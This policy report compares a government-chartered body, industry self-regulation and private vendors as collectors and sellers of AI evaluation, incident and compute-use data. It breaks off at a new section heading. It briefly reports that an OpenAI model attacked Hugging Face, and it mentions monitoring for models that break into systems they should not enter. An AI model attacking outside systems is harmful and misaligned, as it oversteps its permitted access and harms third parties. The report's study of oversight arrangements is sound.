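# Who should collect and sell AI evaluation, incident and compute-use data: a government-chartered body or private providers

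## The three kinds of data and who holds them in late 2026

People outside an AI company judge its models from three kinds of record. An evaluation result gives the outcome of testing a model or auditing its developer's safety practices, along with the method and the model version. An incident report describes an event in which an AI system caused harm or crossed a limit set for it. A compute-use record shows how much computing power someone used, where, and for what kind of AI work. Developers, the companies that build the models, hold most of these records, and the cloud providers that rent them computers hold much of the rest. Governments, firms and researchers disagree about whether anyone else who collects the data should be a government-chartered body, an industry association or competing private providers, and about what users of the data should pay.

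Suppose an insurer, a regulator and a hospital all need data about the same model. The insurer wants to price a policy covering damage the model might do, so it needs a failure rate. Twelve serious failures in three million tasks is a hundred times the rate of twelve in three hundred million. The developer has reports of the twelve failures, if anyone wrote them up, while a cloud provider may have the count of tasks. The regulator wants to know whether the model could help an amateur attack a water utility, and whether another company is training a stronger one. The hospital wants to use the model to summarise patients' notes and needs its error rate on notes like the hospital's own. All three can read what the developer chooses to publish, but they need permission from whoever holds the rest of the data to see it.

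### What the records contain

Artificial Analysis' *The model intelligence API*, the product page of a private benchmarking firm, shows an example of a simple evaluation result. The sample record for Anthropic's model Claude Opus 5.5 lists the model's name and developer, a score of 59.1 out of 100 on the firm's composite index of tests, a price of $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens, the output speed, and a time per task of 25.4 minutes. A token is a word or part of one. The data feed also includes the index's version number, which readers need to compare new scores safely with old ones.

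A buyer choosing between models can use that information, but it doesn't cover what a model might do in the wrong hands. A safety evaluation needs further fields, chiefly about the conditions of the test. Several evaluators have adopted AEF-1, a voluntary standard on minimum operating conditions that includes questions about conflicts of interest. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* describes a disclosure under AEF-1 by SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' abilities in biology. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, had agreed to give SecureBio five business days with its Astra model before release. SecureBio narrowed its assessment and ended up with four days, although according to the standard an independent evaluation often needs 20 or more. A clean result is weaker evidence after four days than after 20, so a record that omits the test window can badly mislead an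 insurer.

Safety evaluations are also sensitive for a more direct reason. The Next Web's *Five AI labs now let the US government test their models* reports that developers often give government testers versions with reduced safeguards, so the testers can probe for routes to biological weapons or automated cyberattacks. A full account of such a test would be useful to an attacker.

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI disclosed that one of its models had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI tools. A usable incident report would identify the model and version, its task, the limit it crossed, the systems it reached, who noticed and when, the damage, and the repair. A report of a near miss, an event that could have become an incident but did not, would have the same fields with the damage left blank. Often only the developer can fill in every field. *The Role of Governments in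 Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop, 2024) sorts the holders of such information by their place in the supply chain. When a language learner uses Duolingo Max, which runs on OpenAI's GPT-4, Duolingo receives the usage data. The model's host processes the same data, but users and application makers expect it to respect their privacy. If a developer releases a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) for anyone to download, the hosts may be small and scattered, which makes it hard to collect usage data from them at scale.

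Regulators want incident reports so they can act on them, insurers so they can set premiums, and rival developers so they can avoid the same failure. The reports may contain users' private prompts, and a precise description of a misuse can help others repeat it. Companies also have their own reasons not to disclose incidents, which any reporting law has to account for.

A compute-use record starts as something close to a bill. It lists the customer, the number and type of chips, the hours, the location and the purpose, such as training a new model or running an existing one for users. One can estimate the total computation, in floating-point operations (FLOP), by multiplying the number of chips by the operations each can perform per second, the share of that capacity in use, and the number of seconds. For example, ten thousand chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second and running at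 40% of capacity for 30 days, perform about 10²⁵ FLOP. The provider knows the chips and the hours because it charges for them, but it may have to ask the customer about the purpose.

Stein and colleagues suggested that governments ask model hosts for the volume of use by industry and by region. These figures would show, for example, whether a critical sector depended on a single model, and would give the insurer the denominator it needs to calculate incident rates. The objection they list is that the figures would also show competitors which industries and regions nobody is serving yet. They argue more broadly that linking the records, such as an incident to the usage behind it, makes them more valuable, and that governments are best placed to do this. Their evidence comes mostly from medicine, transport and online platforms, because there was little such monitoring of AI to study in 2024.

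### Who could supply them

Supplying this kind of data involves collecting records, verifying them, publishing some and possibly selling the rest. In car safety, one agency does nearly all of this. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration runs cars with dummies inside them into walls, analyses the measurements, shares them with the public and sets national standards. The Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) compares this work with AI testing. But these jobs could easily be divided among several organizations. A public agency could collect incident reports, a university could check them, and a private firm could buy a copy and sell its analysis to insurers. A good argument for public collection therefore doesn't by itself rule out private sale.

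The candidates for these jobs fall into four groups. A government agency runs on public money and answers to elected officials. A chartered body outside the civil service has a task set by law, but its own staff and often its own income. The US Congress created one in 2002, the nonprofit Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, to inspect the auditors of listed companies. An industry self-regulatory body consists of firms that write and enforce rules for their own trade, sometimes under a government supervisor that can overrule them. AI has at most parts of such a body. AEF-1, for example, is a shared standard, but evaluators are free to ignore it.

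That leaves competing firms and nonprofits. Government can leave them alone or license them as independent verification organisations (IVOs), private evaluators that check AI systems or developers against set requirements. California has moved towards licensing. Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* reports that Governor Gavin Newsom signed one law in 2026 that sets standards for IVOs and another that creates a registry of evaluators.

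### Why one supplier may be cheaper than several

Unlike most goods, data are not used up when someone uses them. If the insurer reads an evaluation result, the hospital can still read it. Visitors to Arena, for example, a company that grew out of a student project at the University of California, Berkeley, compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. According to *Arena owns model feedback loop*, by the private-market research firm Sacra, the same votes feed a public ranking, private tests for paying customers, and a product that decides which model should handle a given request.

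Collecting the data also costs far more than copying it. If a thorough evaluation costs $1 million to carry out and each copy of the results costs $1 to deliver, one supplier with 500 buyers has to recover $2,001 from each. If two suppliers each run the same evaluation and split the buyers evenly, each has to recover $4,001 per buyer. In general, with a collection cost F and a copying cost c, one supplier serves n buyers for F + cn, while two spend 2F + cn. Economists call a market that one supplier can serve more cheaply than two or more a natural monopoly. A supplier with more buyers than its rivals can undercut them until they leave, and then little stops it from raising the price.

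This makes a natural monopoly likely for AI data, but only where a second supplier would collect the same data. Two agencies asking the same cloud provider for the same usage figures would duplicate work. When two teams look for the same danger by different methods, however, they produce two pieces of evidence, so paying F a second time buys more evidence. Test questions are also an exception to the rule that using data doesn't use it up, because a developer that trains a model on them ruins them as a test. Keeping them secret therefore has value. Kelley (2026) reported in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) launched a platform in July 2026 that grades models on exclusive data.

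### Government testers and outside evaluators

The main US government tester is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small office within NIST. It opened in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and since autumn 2026 its official name has been the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. In May 2026 Google, Microsoft and xAI joined OpenAI and Anthropic in offering it their models before release. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations. According to The Next Web, companies can withdraw from the agreements at any time, and CAISI cannot compel a test or block a release.

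The public sees less of this work than it did a year ago. In June 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, administration officials told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while they put a new executive order into effect, though testing continued. The order, which Newsday (2026) describes, lets the government vet the most advanced models for up to a month before release if the developer agrees. The framework for this vetting was still confidential on 9 September, when Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) urged the president to release it. The US government therefore holds many evaluation results that insurers and hospitals cannot read.

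CAISI also has little money. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* puts its budget at $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the two previous years. A bill in the House of Representatives would provide $20 million a year, and its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thinks the job needs closer to $100 million. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that Britain's counterpart, the AI Security Institute, has almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff; the Associated Press later put the budget ratio at about eight to one. The British institute has no direct regulatory powers either. Still, the reports that OpenAI and Anthropic published in 2026 on their strongest models listed several vulnerabilities that the British testers had found and none from CAISI.

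Andrew Freedman, who heads the nonprofit Fathom, told NPR that he estimates there are a few dozen evaluation organisations worldwide outside government. Besides SecureBio, they include the nonprofits METR, Transluce and Palisade Research. Accenture, a for-profit consultancy, began a partnership with Anthropic in September 2026 that places Accenture's evaluators inside Anthropic with access like an employee's. Evaluators depend on developers for access and sometimes for income, which affects their independence. Dave Kasten of Palisade said that outside testers often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a public release.

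An evaluator needs computers, test data and funding as well as access to the model. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examines who controls these resources in twelve African projects and the three published joint exercises of the international network of AI safety institutes. Teams that designed their own tests but did not control the resources were coded as partially independent at most. In a 2025 joint exercise, Kenya's institute built new tasks on fraud and phishing and translated test data into Kiswahili, but the published documents show no sign that it ran a model itself. Twelve projects is a small sample, and the coding relies on public documents. The distinction between designing tests and controlling resources is still useful, because a new data body could have full legal authority to evaluate models and yet depend on others for all the resources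 it needs.

### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

President Donald Trump signed the Accord on 29 September 2026 with executives of six companies: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI. "Super intelligence" is the administration's preferred term for artificial intelligence. The document is one page long, as Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) notes, and sets out four layers of control. Each company monitors its models during training and deployment, especially for cyber, biological and chemical threats and for models that break into systems they should not enter. An internal team checks that the monitoring works. An independent external auditor or evaluator also assesses it. A committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes the problems they identify.

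All of this is voluntary. Trump called the Accord "morally binding", according to KIOS's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), and the text leaves open turning the steps into law later. The first deadlines came on 3 December, when the White House met the signatories. CNA (2026) reported that the companies agreed to form the internal team, hire the external auditor and announce a process for implementing internal controls by 31 December 2026. They committed to minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027, and will "aim" to have an independent board committee review compliance by then.

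The Accord produces new evaluation results but sets up no common body to collect them. Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that the agreement establishes no common government-appointed auditor and no single testing methodology, although the companies will meet regularly to develop standards. Six auditors could therefore use six different methods. Their reports go to the boards of the companies they audit, and none of the four layers gives insurers, hospitals or even regulators a right to see them.

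### What is on sale

A market in evaluation data already exists, and parts of it are large. Artificial Analysis' *Access the world's leading insights on AI* lists a subscription at $417 a month per seat, billed yearly at just over $5,000. The firm also offers a free data feed for internal use by organisations with fewer than 150 employees. A larger organisation, such as a sizeable hospital, would have to ask for a quote.

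Arena keeps its public ranking free and sells detailed evaluations, mostly to model developers. Customers get results and, as SiliconANGLE (2026) reported, samples of the underlying feedback to verify them. Arena charges according to the number of comparisons, votes and prompts, according to Sacra's *$100M/year Nielsen of LLMs*. Its chief executive, Angelopoulos, announced in *$100M in eight months* that annualised revenue had passed $100 million within eight months of launch. This income depends on usage and does not recur automatically, as reported in The Next Web's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026). Sacra estimates that a rival, Design Arena, had reached $60 million by July 2026, also mainly from contracts with developers. Two sellers of this size do not look like a natural monopoly. But both sell private tests of new models and must pay to collect new data for each customer,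 so they benefit less from cheap copying than the seller of one standard record would.

Data about computing power come from different vendors. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, sells institutional customers a model of more than 5,000 data centres. It builds the model from permits, property records, power data and satellite images. Another of its products estimates chip shipments and each large customer's installed computing power. DC Hub, a much smaller vendor, sells data on data centres at a published price. At least two competing indexes track chip rental prices. SemiAnalysis distributes one through Bloomberg, the financial data service. The firm Silicon Data produces the other, and CME Group (2026), which runs derivatives exchanges, announced plans in August for futures contracts on it.

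| Seller | What the buyer gets | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis | Scores, prices and speeds of AI models | $417 a month per seat, billed yearly; larger organisations by quote |
| Arena | Private evaluations from users' votes, with samples of the data | By volume of comparisons, votes and prompts |
| SemiAnalysis | Estimates of chip shipments and installed computing power | On request |
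| SemiAnalysis' *GPU Rental Pricing* | Daily chip rental prices, with more than 11 million data points | On request |
| DC Hub | Data on data-centre facilities | From $699 a month for enterprises |

There is so far no comparable trade in incident reports, which civil society groups compile into public databases, largely from public channels. Vendors of compute data estimate how many chips exist, where they are and what they cost to rent, but none of their products contains compute-use records in the strict sense. A regulator who wants to know which customer used 10²⁵ FLOP last month, and for what purpose, still has to ask the cloud provider.

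## The case for a single government-chartered body

Unless a law requires them to share it, cloud providers can withhold customer records from a regulator, and developers can keep incident reports to themselves. Companies with a good safety record have more reason to volunteer their data than companies with a bad one, so voluntary reporting will probably make the industry look safer than it is. Only a legislature can require every developer to report. In Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* (2025), Caroline Jeanmarie of the Future Society, an AI governance nonprofit, says that the US government typically learns of AI failures from the media. Pre-release testing is voluntary too, since CAISI can't require it.

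A legal duty to report doesn't make everyone comply. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence of low compliance with compulsory reporting of bad reactions to vaccines. A public body would therefore need staff to look for unreported incidents and the power to penalize companies that hide them. A private provider can't legally require companies to report incidents or penalize those that don't.

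The same law could set a single reporting format. Suppose one developer reports 40 incidents in a year and another reports 12. The first may be more dangerous, or it may count near misses that the second leaves out. The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention Preparedness Athens 2025 Report* (2026) lists inconsistent definitions first among the problems it identifies. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, argues for a framework prescribed by one government body, partly to prevent gaps in the data. Sean McGregor, who launched the open-source AI Incident Database, told Bloomberg Government that people trust aviation because the government collects accident data and knows how safe flying is per mile. The equivalent measure for AI would be failures per million tasks. This argument supports having one body set the format,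 but several collectors could use it.

Some findings can't go into an open database. A public body can classify what its testers learn about weapons, compare it with intelligence that companies may not see, and alert the officials who would have to respond. *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) proposes that AI providers define in advance which events count as incidents and promptly notify a government agency when one occurs. The agency would act to contain it, and the providers would then strengthen their defences. Private evaluators can hold security clearances too, so secrecy alone doesn't require a government evaluator, but the authority to contain an incident is much harder to delegate.

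A public body also doesn't need to keep developers as customers. A developer that dislikes a strict private evaluator can hire a more lenient one next time, which gives private evaluators a reason to be lenient. If one body with legal powers did all the evaluating, developers could not switch. Because taxes or a levy would fund the work, the body could also give its results to hospitals, insurers and regulators free of charge.

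### Three plans for a federal incident database

The most concrete American proposals concern incident reports. *Message Incoming* (Croxton, Robusto and colleagues, 2024), written for the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, proposed a national AI Incident Reporting Hub. The Future Society called for a national incident database in December 2025. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, recommends a database with a voluntary and a compulsory track. None of the three proposals covers compute-use records.

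| | Incident Reporting Hub | Future Society database | CSIS two-track database |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Companies, researchers, civil society, the public | Companies | Companies |
| Compulsory | Nothing | Deaths, disruption of critical infrastructure, chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats | Severe incidents in healthcare and critical infrastructure |
| Voluntary | Everything | Near misses and operational failures | Routine incidents |
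| Who sees what | Agencies see sensitive details; contributors can see redacted reports; the public sees less | Government and companies share lessons; no detailed access rules | Insurers and others get anonymised data; severe reports stay out of lawsuits and freedom-of-information releases |
| Who pays | Congress would appropriate $10–25 million a year; source of the money undecided | No funder named | No funder named |

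Croxton and colleagues would most likely house the hub at NIST, because NIST works with companies on standards but doesn't police them. NASA runs aviation's confidential reporting system for similar reasons. People who file reports could give their names only to the hub's staff. A company would lose its advance access to other contributors' reports if it refused to let them read a redacted version of its own, which gives firms a reason beyond goodwill to contribute. But the hub's staff could share reports with the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission, so a company's lawyers would surely ask how it would be protected if it came forward. Croxton and colleagues want steps to minimise retribution against such companies but don't specify any.

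The hub would accept reports of confirmed harms and of situations likely to cause harm, including dangerous capabilities, so it would receive some evaluation results. Existing private databases mostly collect incidents the press has already covered, which Croxton and colleagues think are a small fraction of the total. *Establishing an AI Incident Reporting Database* (2025), a memo from Americans for Responsible Innovation, adds that NIST's researchers could use the reports to classify incidents and write standards.

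Croxton and colleagues' budget range for the hub looks low for compulsory reporting. They based the bottom of the range on the AI Safety Institute's initial funding. For the top, they looked to a compulsory federal programme for cyber incidents, which received $73.9 million in 2024, about three times their upper figure. Bommasani and colleagues report that administering and reviewing those cyber reports is estimated to cost billions of dollars over ten years. They expect the benefits to be larger still, but if Congress made AI reporting compulsory on the hub's budget, many of the reports would probably go unread.

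Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Bloomberg Government that sweeping requirements would burden companies and might not produce useful information. He would focus on critical incidents involving specific capabilities, which is close to the compulsory part of the Future Society's plan. He also worries that an incident report could help someone sue the company that filed it. Jeanmarie replied that a company that takes part, learns from other firms' incidents and makes improvements has written proof of due diligence. That proof helps companies that made improvements, but a company that filed reports and changed nothing has documented its own negligence, and regulators need reports from such companies most.

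CSIS has a better proposal, which is to protect compulsory reports by statute from discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side can demand the other's documents. CSIS is mainly concerned with insurance. State regulators have approved more than 80 percent of insurers' requests to exclude AI-related damage from corporate policies, and insurers want these exclusions partly because no single insurer has enough loss data to set a price. Under the CSIS proposal, companies that report voluntarily would get confidentiality and a safe harbour from enforcement. CSIS thinks this voluntary track needs no legislation, which seems optimistic because NIST has no enforcement powers to waive and can't promise leniency on behalf of state attorneys general.

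CSIS also describes a remarkable consensus behind its recommendation. In July 2026, 37 co-authors, including people from insurers, Anthropic and OpenAI, recommended a voluntary, anonymised database at NIST. The academics Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, who doubt that insurers can regulate AI, want regulators to mandate standardised data collection. Illinois passed a law requiring developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. All of them agree that someone should collect the data, but they disagree about whether this should be compulsory, and the power to compel is the main reason for having a government body do it. CSIS also recommends licensing private IVOs, so it is not arguing for a public monopoly. The nonprofit Fathom developed the IVO idea and sponsored the CSIS research.

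### The Paris repository

The nearest thing to a public directory of evaluation results is a promise that governments and companies made on 9 November 2026, at a meeting hosted by President Emmanuel Macron of France. They made it in the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026). In the text that the Government of the Netherlands published as the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), the signatories agree to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standardised format and to create a shared public repository. The repository could include benchmarking tools, risk assessments, stress-test results, and protocols for red-teaming, which means deliberately attacking a model to find its weaknesses. The hospital choosing between two models could then look up both in one place.

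The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six states, ten companies and four civil society groups as signatories. The Dutch list, published a day later, adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom but omits the company Sakana AI. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral are on both lists. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, reported that the United States, China, Google and Meta had not signed.

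The declaration names no host, budget or deadline for the repository. It leaves "non-sensitive" undefined, so a developer could withhold an embarrassing result by calling it sensitive. The signatories commit to information sharing, reporting and early warning systems for incidents, and recognise the value of strengthening existing reporting arrangements. They leave open whether a cooperation mechanism would help and what it would cover. A repository that included American government results looks unlikely for now. According to UA.News' *US did not support France's initiative on advanced AI safety* (2026), which relays reporting by Politico Europe, the United States declined to back a French plan for a G7 group that would test advanced models and share information on incidents. A White House representative cited the risk of unnecessary bureaucracy.

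### Agencies and chartered bodies

An agency such as NIST belongs to the executive branch, so federal scales limit its pay and its director answers to the president through a cabinet secretary. A chartered body outside the civil service can hire on its own terms. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, for example, gets most of its money from a compulsory fee on listed companies and brokers. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US financial markets, appoints the board's members and approves its budget and rules. An AI body could copy these staffing and funding arrangements. It would have more trouble copying the board's work, because auditors apply settled accounting standards, while AI evaluators still disagree about which tests to run.

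The choice between an agency and a chartered body matters most for pay. A sought-after AI engineer can earn about $1 million a year, while the ordinary federal scale stops just under $200,000. At the market rate, CAISI's whole budget of $10 million would hire ten engineers and leave nothing for computers. A chartered body can pay above the federal scale if its levy is large enough, and the accounting board has paid its members more than $500,000 a year. An agency has to find people who will take less, and some will. Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, gave up valuable stock and moved across the country to direct CAISI in 2026. The vulnerabilities that Britain's institute found are also evidence that a well-funded government tester can do the job. Pay is a weaker objection for incident reports, because following them up mainly takes investigators, not people who could build a frontier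 model.

Slow rulemaking is a problem for both agencies and chartered bodies. CSIS notes that Congress debated cybersecurity legislation from the mid-1990s into the 2020s and passed only narrow statutes, while insurers' requirements shaped what companies did. After a law passes, an agency still has to write the rules, and the one responsible for the 2022 cyber-incident reporting law missed its October 2025 deadline for the final rule. A chartered body may draft faster, but it loses some of that time if a supervisor has to approve each rule. One remedy is to put the duty to report in the statute and let the body revise the forms and thresholds itself. Bommasani and colleagues recommend thresholds that policymakers can adapt or replace as the technology changes. That should work for incident reports, because the basic questions about who did what, when and with which model will last for years.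 Evaluation methods go out of date much faster, so a body that needed a formal rule for each new test would always be testing for outdated risks.

### Political control

Burns lasted four days. According to The Next Web, the White House forced Burns out, reportedly because of Burns's connection to Anthropic, a company the administration was fighting. The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after it refused to let its models be used for autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. Chris Fall took over as director, and in June the agency was told to stop publishing assessments. These events seriously weaken the case for an agency. Researchers will be slower to give up stock for a job that can end within a week, and the promise of free results for everyone is worth little if officials can order the agency to stop publishing them.

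Congress has traditionally protected some regulators by giving them several heads who serve fixed terms and whom the president can dismiss only for cause, such as neglect of duty. The Supreme Court upheld this design in 1935. In 2025 President Trump dismissed Rebecca Slaughter from the Federal Trade Commission, which brought the precedent back before the Court in *Trump v. Slaughter*. The Court let the dismissal take effect while it considered the case. Anyone drafting a charter for an AI body now has to assume that a president can remove its heads at will. CAISI's director never had protection from dismissal, so the case doesn't explain Burns's removal, but it weakens the obvious remedy of giving future directors that protection.

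Moving the body outside the civil service doesn't clearly solve this. In 2010 the Supreme Court ruled that the SEC could remove the accounting board's members at will, and in 2021 the SEC removed the board's chair. The members had to be removable because they exercise government power over private firms. An AI body that could compel reports would exercise similar power. The ability to compel reports is the strongest argument for a public body, but it also exposes the body to political control. An independent nonprofit running a voluntary hub would be safer from the White House, but developers could ignore it. Congress could reduce the danger by setting publication dates in law, so that officials would have to break the law to suppress a result.

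### A target for spies

A body that held every developer's incident reports, test results and compute-use records would give a foreign intelligence service one place to break into. Bommasani and colleagues think companies can share sensitive commercial information with government at little risk if the government has good information security, but the US government's record is poor. In 2015 it disclosed that hackers had stolen background-check records on about 21.5 million people from its personnel office.

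CSIS answers that most AI incident reports would be of little use to an attacker. A report that a model invented a medical code or approved a fraudulent invoice doesn't help anyone break into a system, whereas a description of an unpatched software flaw does. This is true of routine failures but not of the worst ones, because a report explaining how someone defeated a model's safeguards is much like a description of an unpatched flaw. Such reports would have to go into a separate classified store, along with the results of weapons-related tests. Developers already hold most of these secrets and are targets themselves, so the body would add another copy to defend. It would face the same attackers as an agency, and might have to build secure systems that an agency could borrow from the rest of government.

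### Scholl's argument against competing auditors

Keller Scholl argues in *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety* that private evaluators' need for business weakens their evaluations. Scholl is criticising Fathom's plan, under which government sets the safety outcomes and licenses independent verification organisations (IVOs), and developers that opt in get partial protection from liability once an IVO certifies them. An IVO that tests more thoroughly than the minimum takes longer and charges more, so developers will go to a quicker and cheaper one. An IVO could lose its licence for poor work, but the harm from a bad certificate may take years to appear, while losing customers hurts the IVO immediately. Scholl's main precedent is the credit rating agencies that approved bad mortgage securities before the 2008 crash.

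Buyers of AI systems may not insist on strict certificates. Someone who buys a building usually wants a strict fire code, Scholl notes, because they don't want it to burn down. A company that buys an AI system has less reason to care if much of the possible harm would fall on other people, and it may even prefer a lax evaluator that leaves the developer free to add features. Fines are also a weak deterrent. The accountants of FTX, the failed cryptocurrency exchange, paid only $745,000.

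Most of this evidence comes from finance, and licensed AI evaluators have almost no track record to check it against. The incentive is still plausible wherever developers choose their evaluators. Government could assign evaluators at random instead, but Scholl objects that this would also destroy the competition that Fathom expects to improve the science of testing. An IVO that gets the same amount of work however well it tests has no commercial reason to test better. A single public body would also have no competitors pushing it to improve, but developers could not switch to a faster evaluator.

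## The case for an industry self-regulatory body

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private organisation that writes and enforces the rules for American brokerage firms, under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission. Brokers pay for FINRA, but they can't switch to a more lenient regulator. In 2026 Google, the head of its AI laboratory and the US Treasury secretary all backed some version of FINRA for AI. With legal authority, such a body could require evaluations and incident reports from every developer of advanced models, without relying on Congress for money or on the president for its leaders.

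### How FINRA works

FINRA is a nonprofit with duties under federal law but, according to its *2025 Industry Snapshot*, is not part of the government. Every brokerage firm has to join before it can trade securities. FINRA has more than 3,000 members, according to Thomas (2026) in *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*. Members can argue against a rule, but a firm that won't accept it has to leave the business. Members' fees pay for most of the work. FINRA (2026) expects operating revenue of $1,623 million in 2026, roughly 160 times CAISI's budget. That revenue includes about $110 million from other regulators that hire FINRA.

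FINRA says its board has 11 public governors, 10 industry governors and its chief executive. Public governors can't have a material business relationship with a broker. Member firms elect seven of the industry governors, with seats divided by size of firm. The board can grow to 25, and under FINRA's *Election Notice* (2026) any extra seats go to public governors. Public governors therefore always outnumber industry ones, but with 11 of 22 seats they can't win a vote by themselves.

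FINRA drafts its own rules, subject to SEC review. A major change goes out for public comment before approval, which often takes a few months. A minor one takes effect as soon as FINRA publishes it, and the SEC then has 60 days to reverse it. FINRA also inspects its members and can fine, suspend or permanently bar them. A firm that objects can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC, and finally to a federal court.

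FINRA makes some of the data it collects public. It publishes prices from corporate-bond trades, and anyone can look up a broker's disciplinary history for free in its BrokerCheck database. With a similar database for AI developers, a hospital could check a developer's past failures before signing a contract.

### What an industry body could do better than an agency

Thomas, a Harvard law student as of April, first argues that competition discourages longer testing, because a developer that tests for longer releases its models later and loses customers to rivals that don't. Anthropic gave a similar reason in early 2026, when it dropped its main safety guarantee for new models. If every developer has to follow the same rule, none loses business by following it. But a government agency's rules would also bind every developer, so this argument supports compulsory rules rather than an industry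 body in particular.

Expertise is a better reason to involve the industry. Much of what an evaluator needs to know about a model's training is either secret or known only to the people who did the work. Companies could lend those engineers to the committees that write tests and reporting forms, though the engineers would have reasons to keep the forms short. Each company would also want its rivals examined closely, and its engineers would be good at spotting incident reports that leave out important information.

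Thomas also expects an industry body to move faster and pay better than a government agency. FINRA can change a minor rule overnight, and industry money could cover market salaries for AI engineers. Thomas admits that Congress could give an agency the same freedom, but argues that it never does. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board comes fairly close to having that freedom, since it collects a compulsory fee and pays high salaries.

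The accounting board, however, lacks FINRA's protection from the president, because the SEC controls its membership, while FINRA's firms and governors choose FINRA's board themselves. Thomas considers a board like FINRA's the best available protection against swings in party politics. The White House could not have removed Burns, CAISI's short-lived director, from such a board. It could still put pressure on the board through the supervisor, which in Thomas's plan approves the budget and can veto new governors.

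### The proposals of 2026

In April Thomas proposed that Congress create a new supervising agency that would recognise the Frontier Model Forum, a voluntary group of leading developers, as the industry's self-regulatory body. Events soon made the idea more attractive to the companies, as fixed rules began to look better than improvised ones. In June US export controls led Anthropic to temporarily disable its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, and OpenAI made significant changes to its Sol model at the government's request before releasing it. Both companies called the government's actions excessive, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg story.

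Google published its own version, *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026), on 25 June. It proposes a frontier AI regulatory organisation, or FARO, funded by industry and overseen by a department such as Commerce, Treasury or Energy. Professional audit firms would check each year whether a developer had followed its own published safety framework. The developer could respond to the findings before the auditor finalised the report and sent it to the FARO in confidence. Insurers would not see the report, and the FARO might receive a milder account than the auditor first wrote. Walker's *Read our white paper on a pragmatic approach to AI governance* (2026) also describes the audits as voluntary.

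Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, went further on 14 July in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. He suggests a federally overseen standards body, funded mostly by industry, with independent technical experts and open-source representatives on its board. Developers would at first volunteer their models for testing up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved effective, models would have to pass them before deployment in the United States. The body would eventually write its own tests and keep them from developers, so that nobody could train a model to pass them. It would then hold evaluation results on nearly all the strongest models. Hassabis wants developers to publish technical summaries called model cards, but doesn't say who would see the body's own results.

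Demis Hassabis hoped to have the body running before the end of the year, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). Kahn (2026), in *A FINRA for AI?*, reported support from Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and even from David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser who generally opposes regulating technology. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted a stronger body: a federal agency like the one for aviation, with the power to block a model's release from the first day.

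Within days Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a plan for an independent AI regulator reporting to the SEC. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, was reviewing it. Nobody outside the administration knew which tests the regulator would run, who would pay for it or what role the SEC would play, so outsiders could not tell what data it would hold.

The plan then stalled. A draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration (Stan, 2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*). On the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* attributes this to public opposition from Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang. Several bipartisan bills in Congress would make audits and incident reports compulsory, but none had become law by late November (Tam, *United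 States*). On 2 December, *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) still listed the FINRA model among ideas that had been proposed, though Ramzanali and Lenhart would prefer a new expert agency.

### Thomas's design

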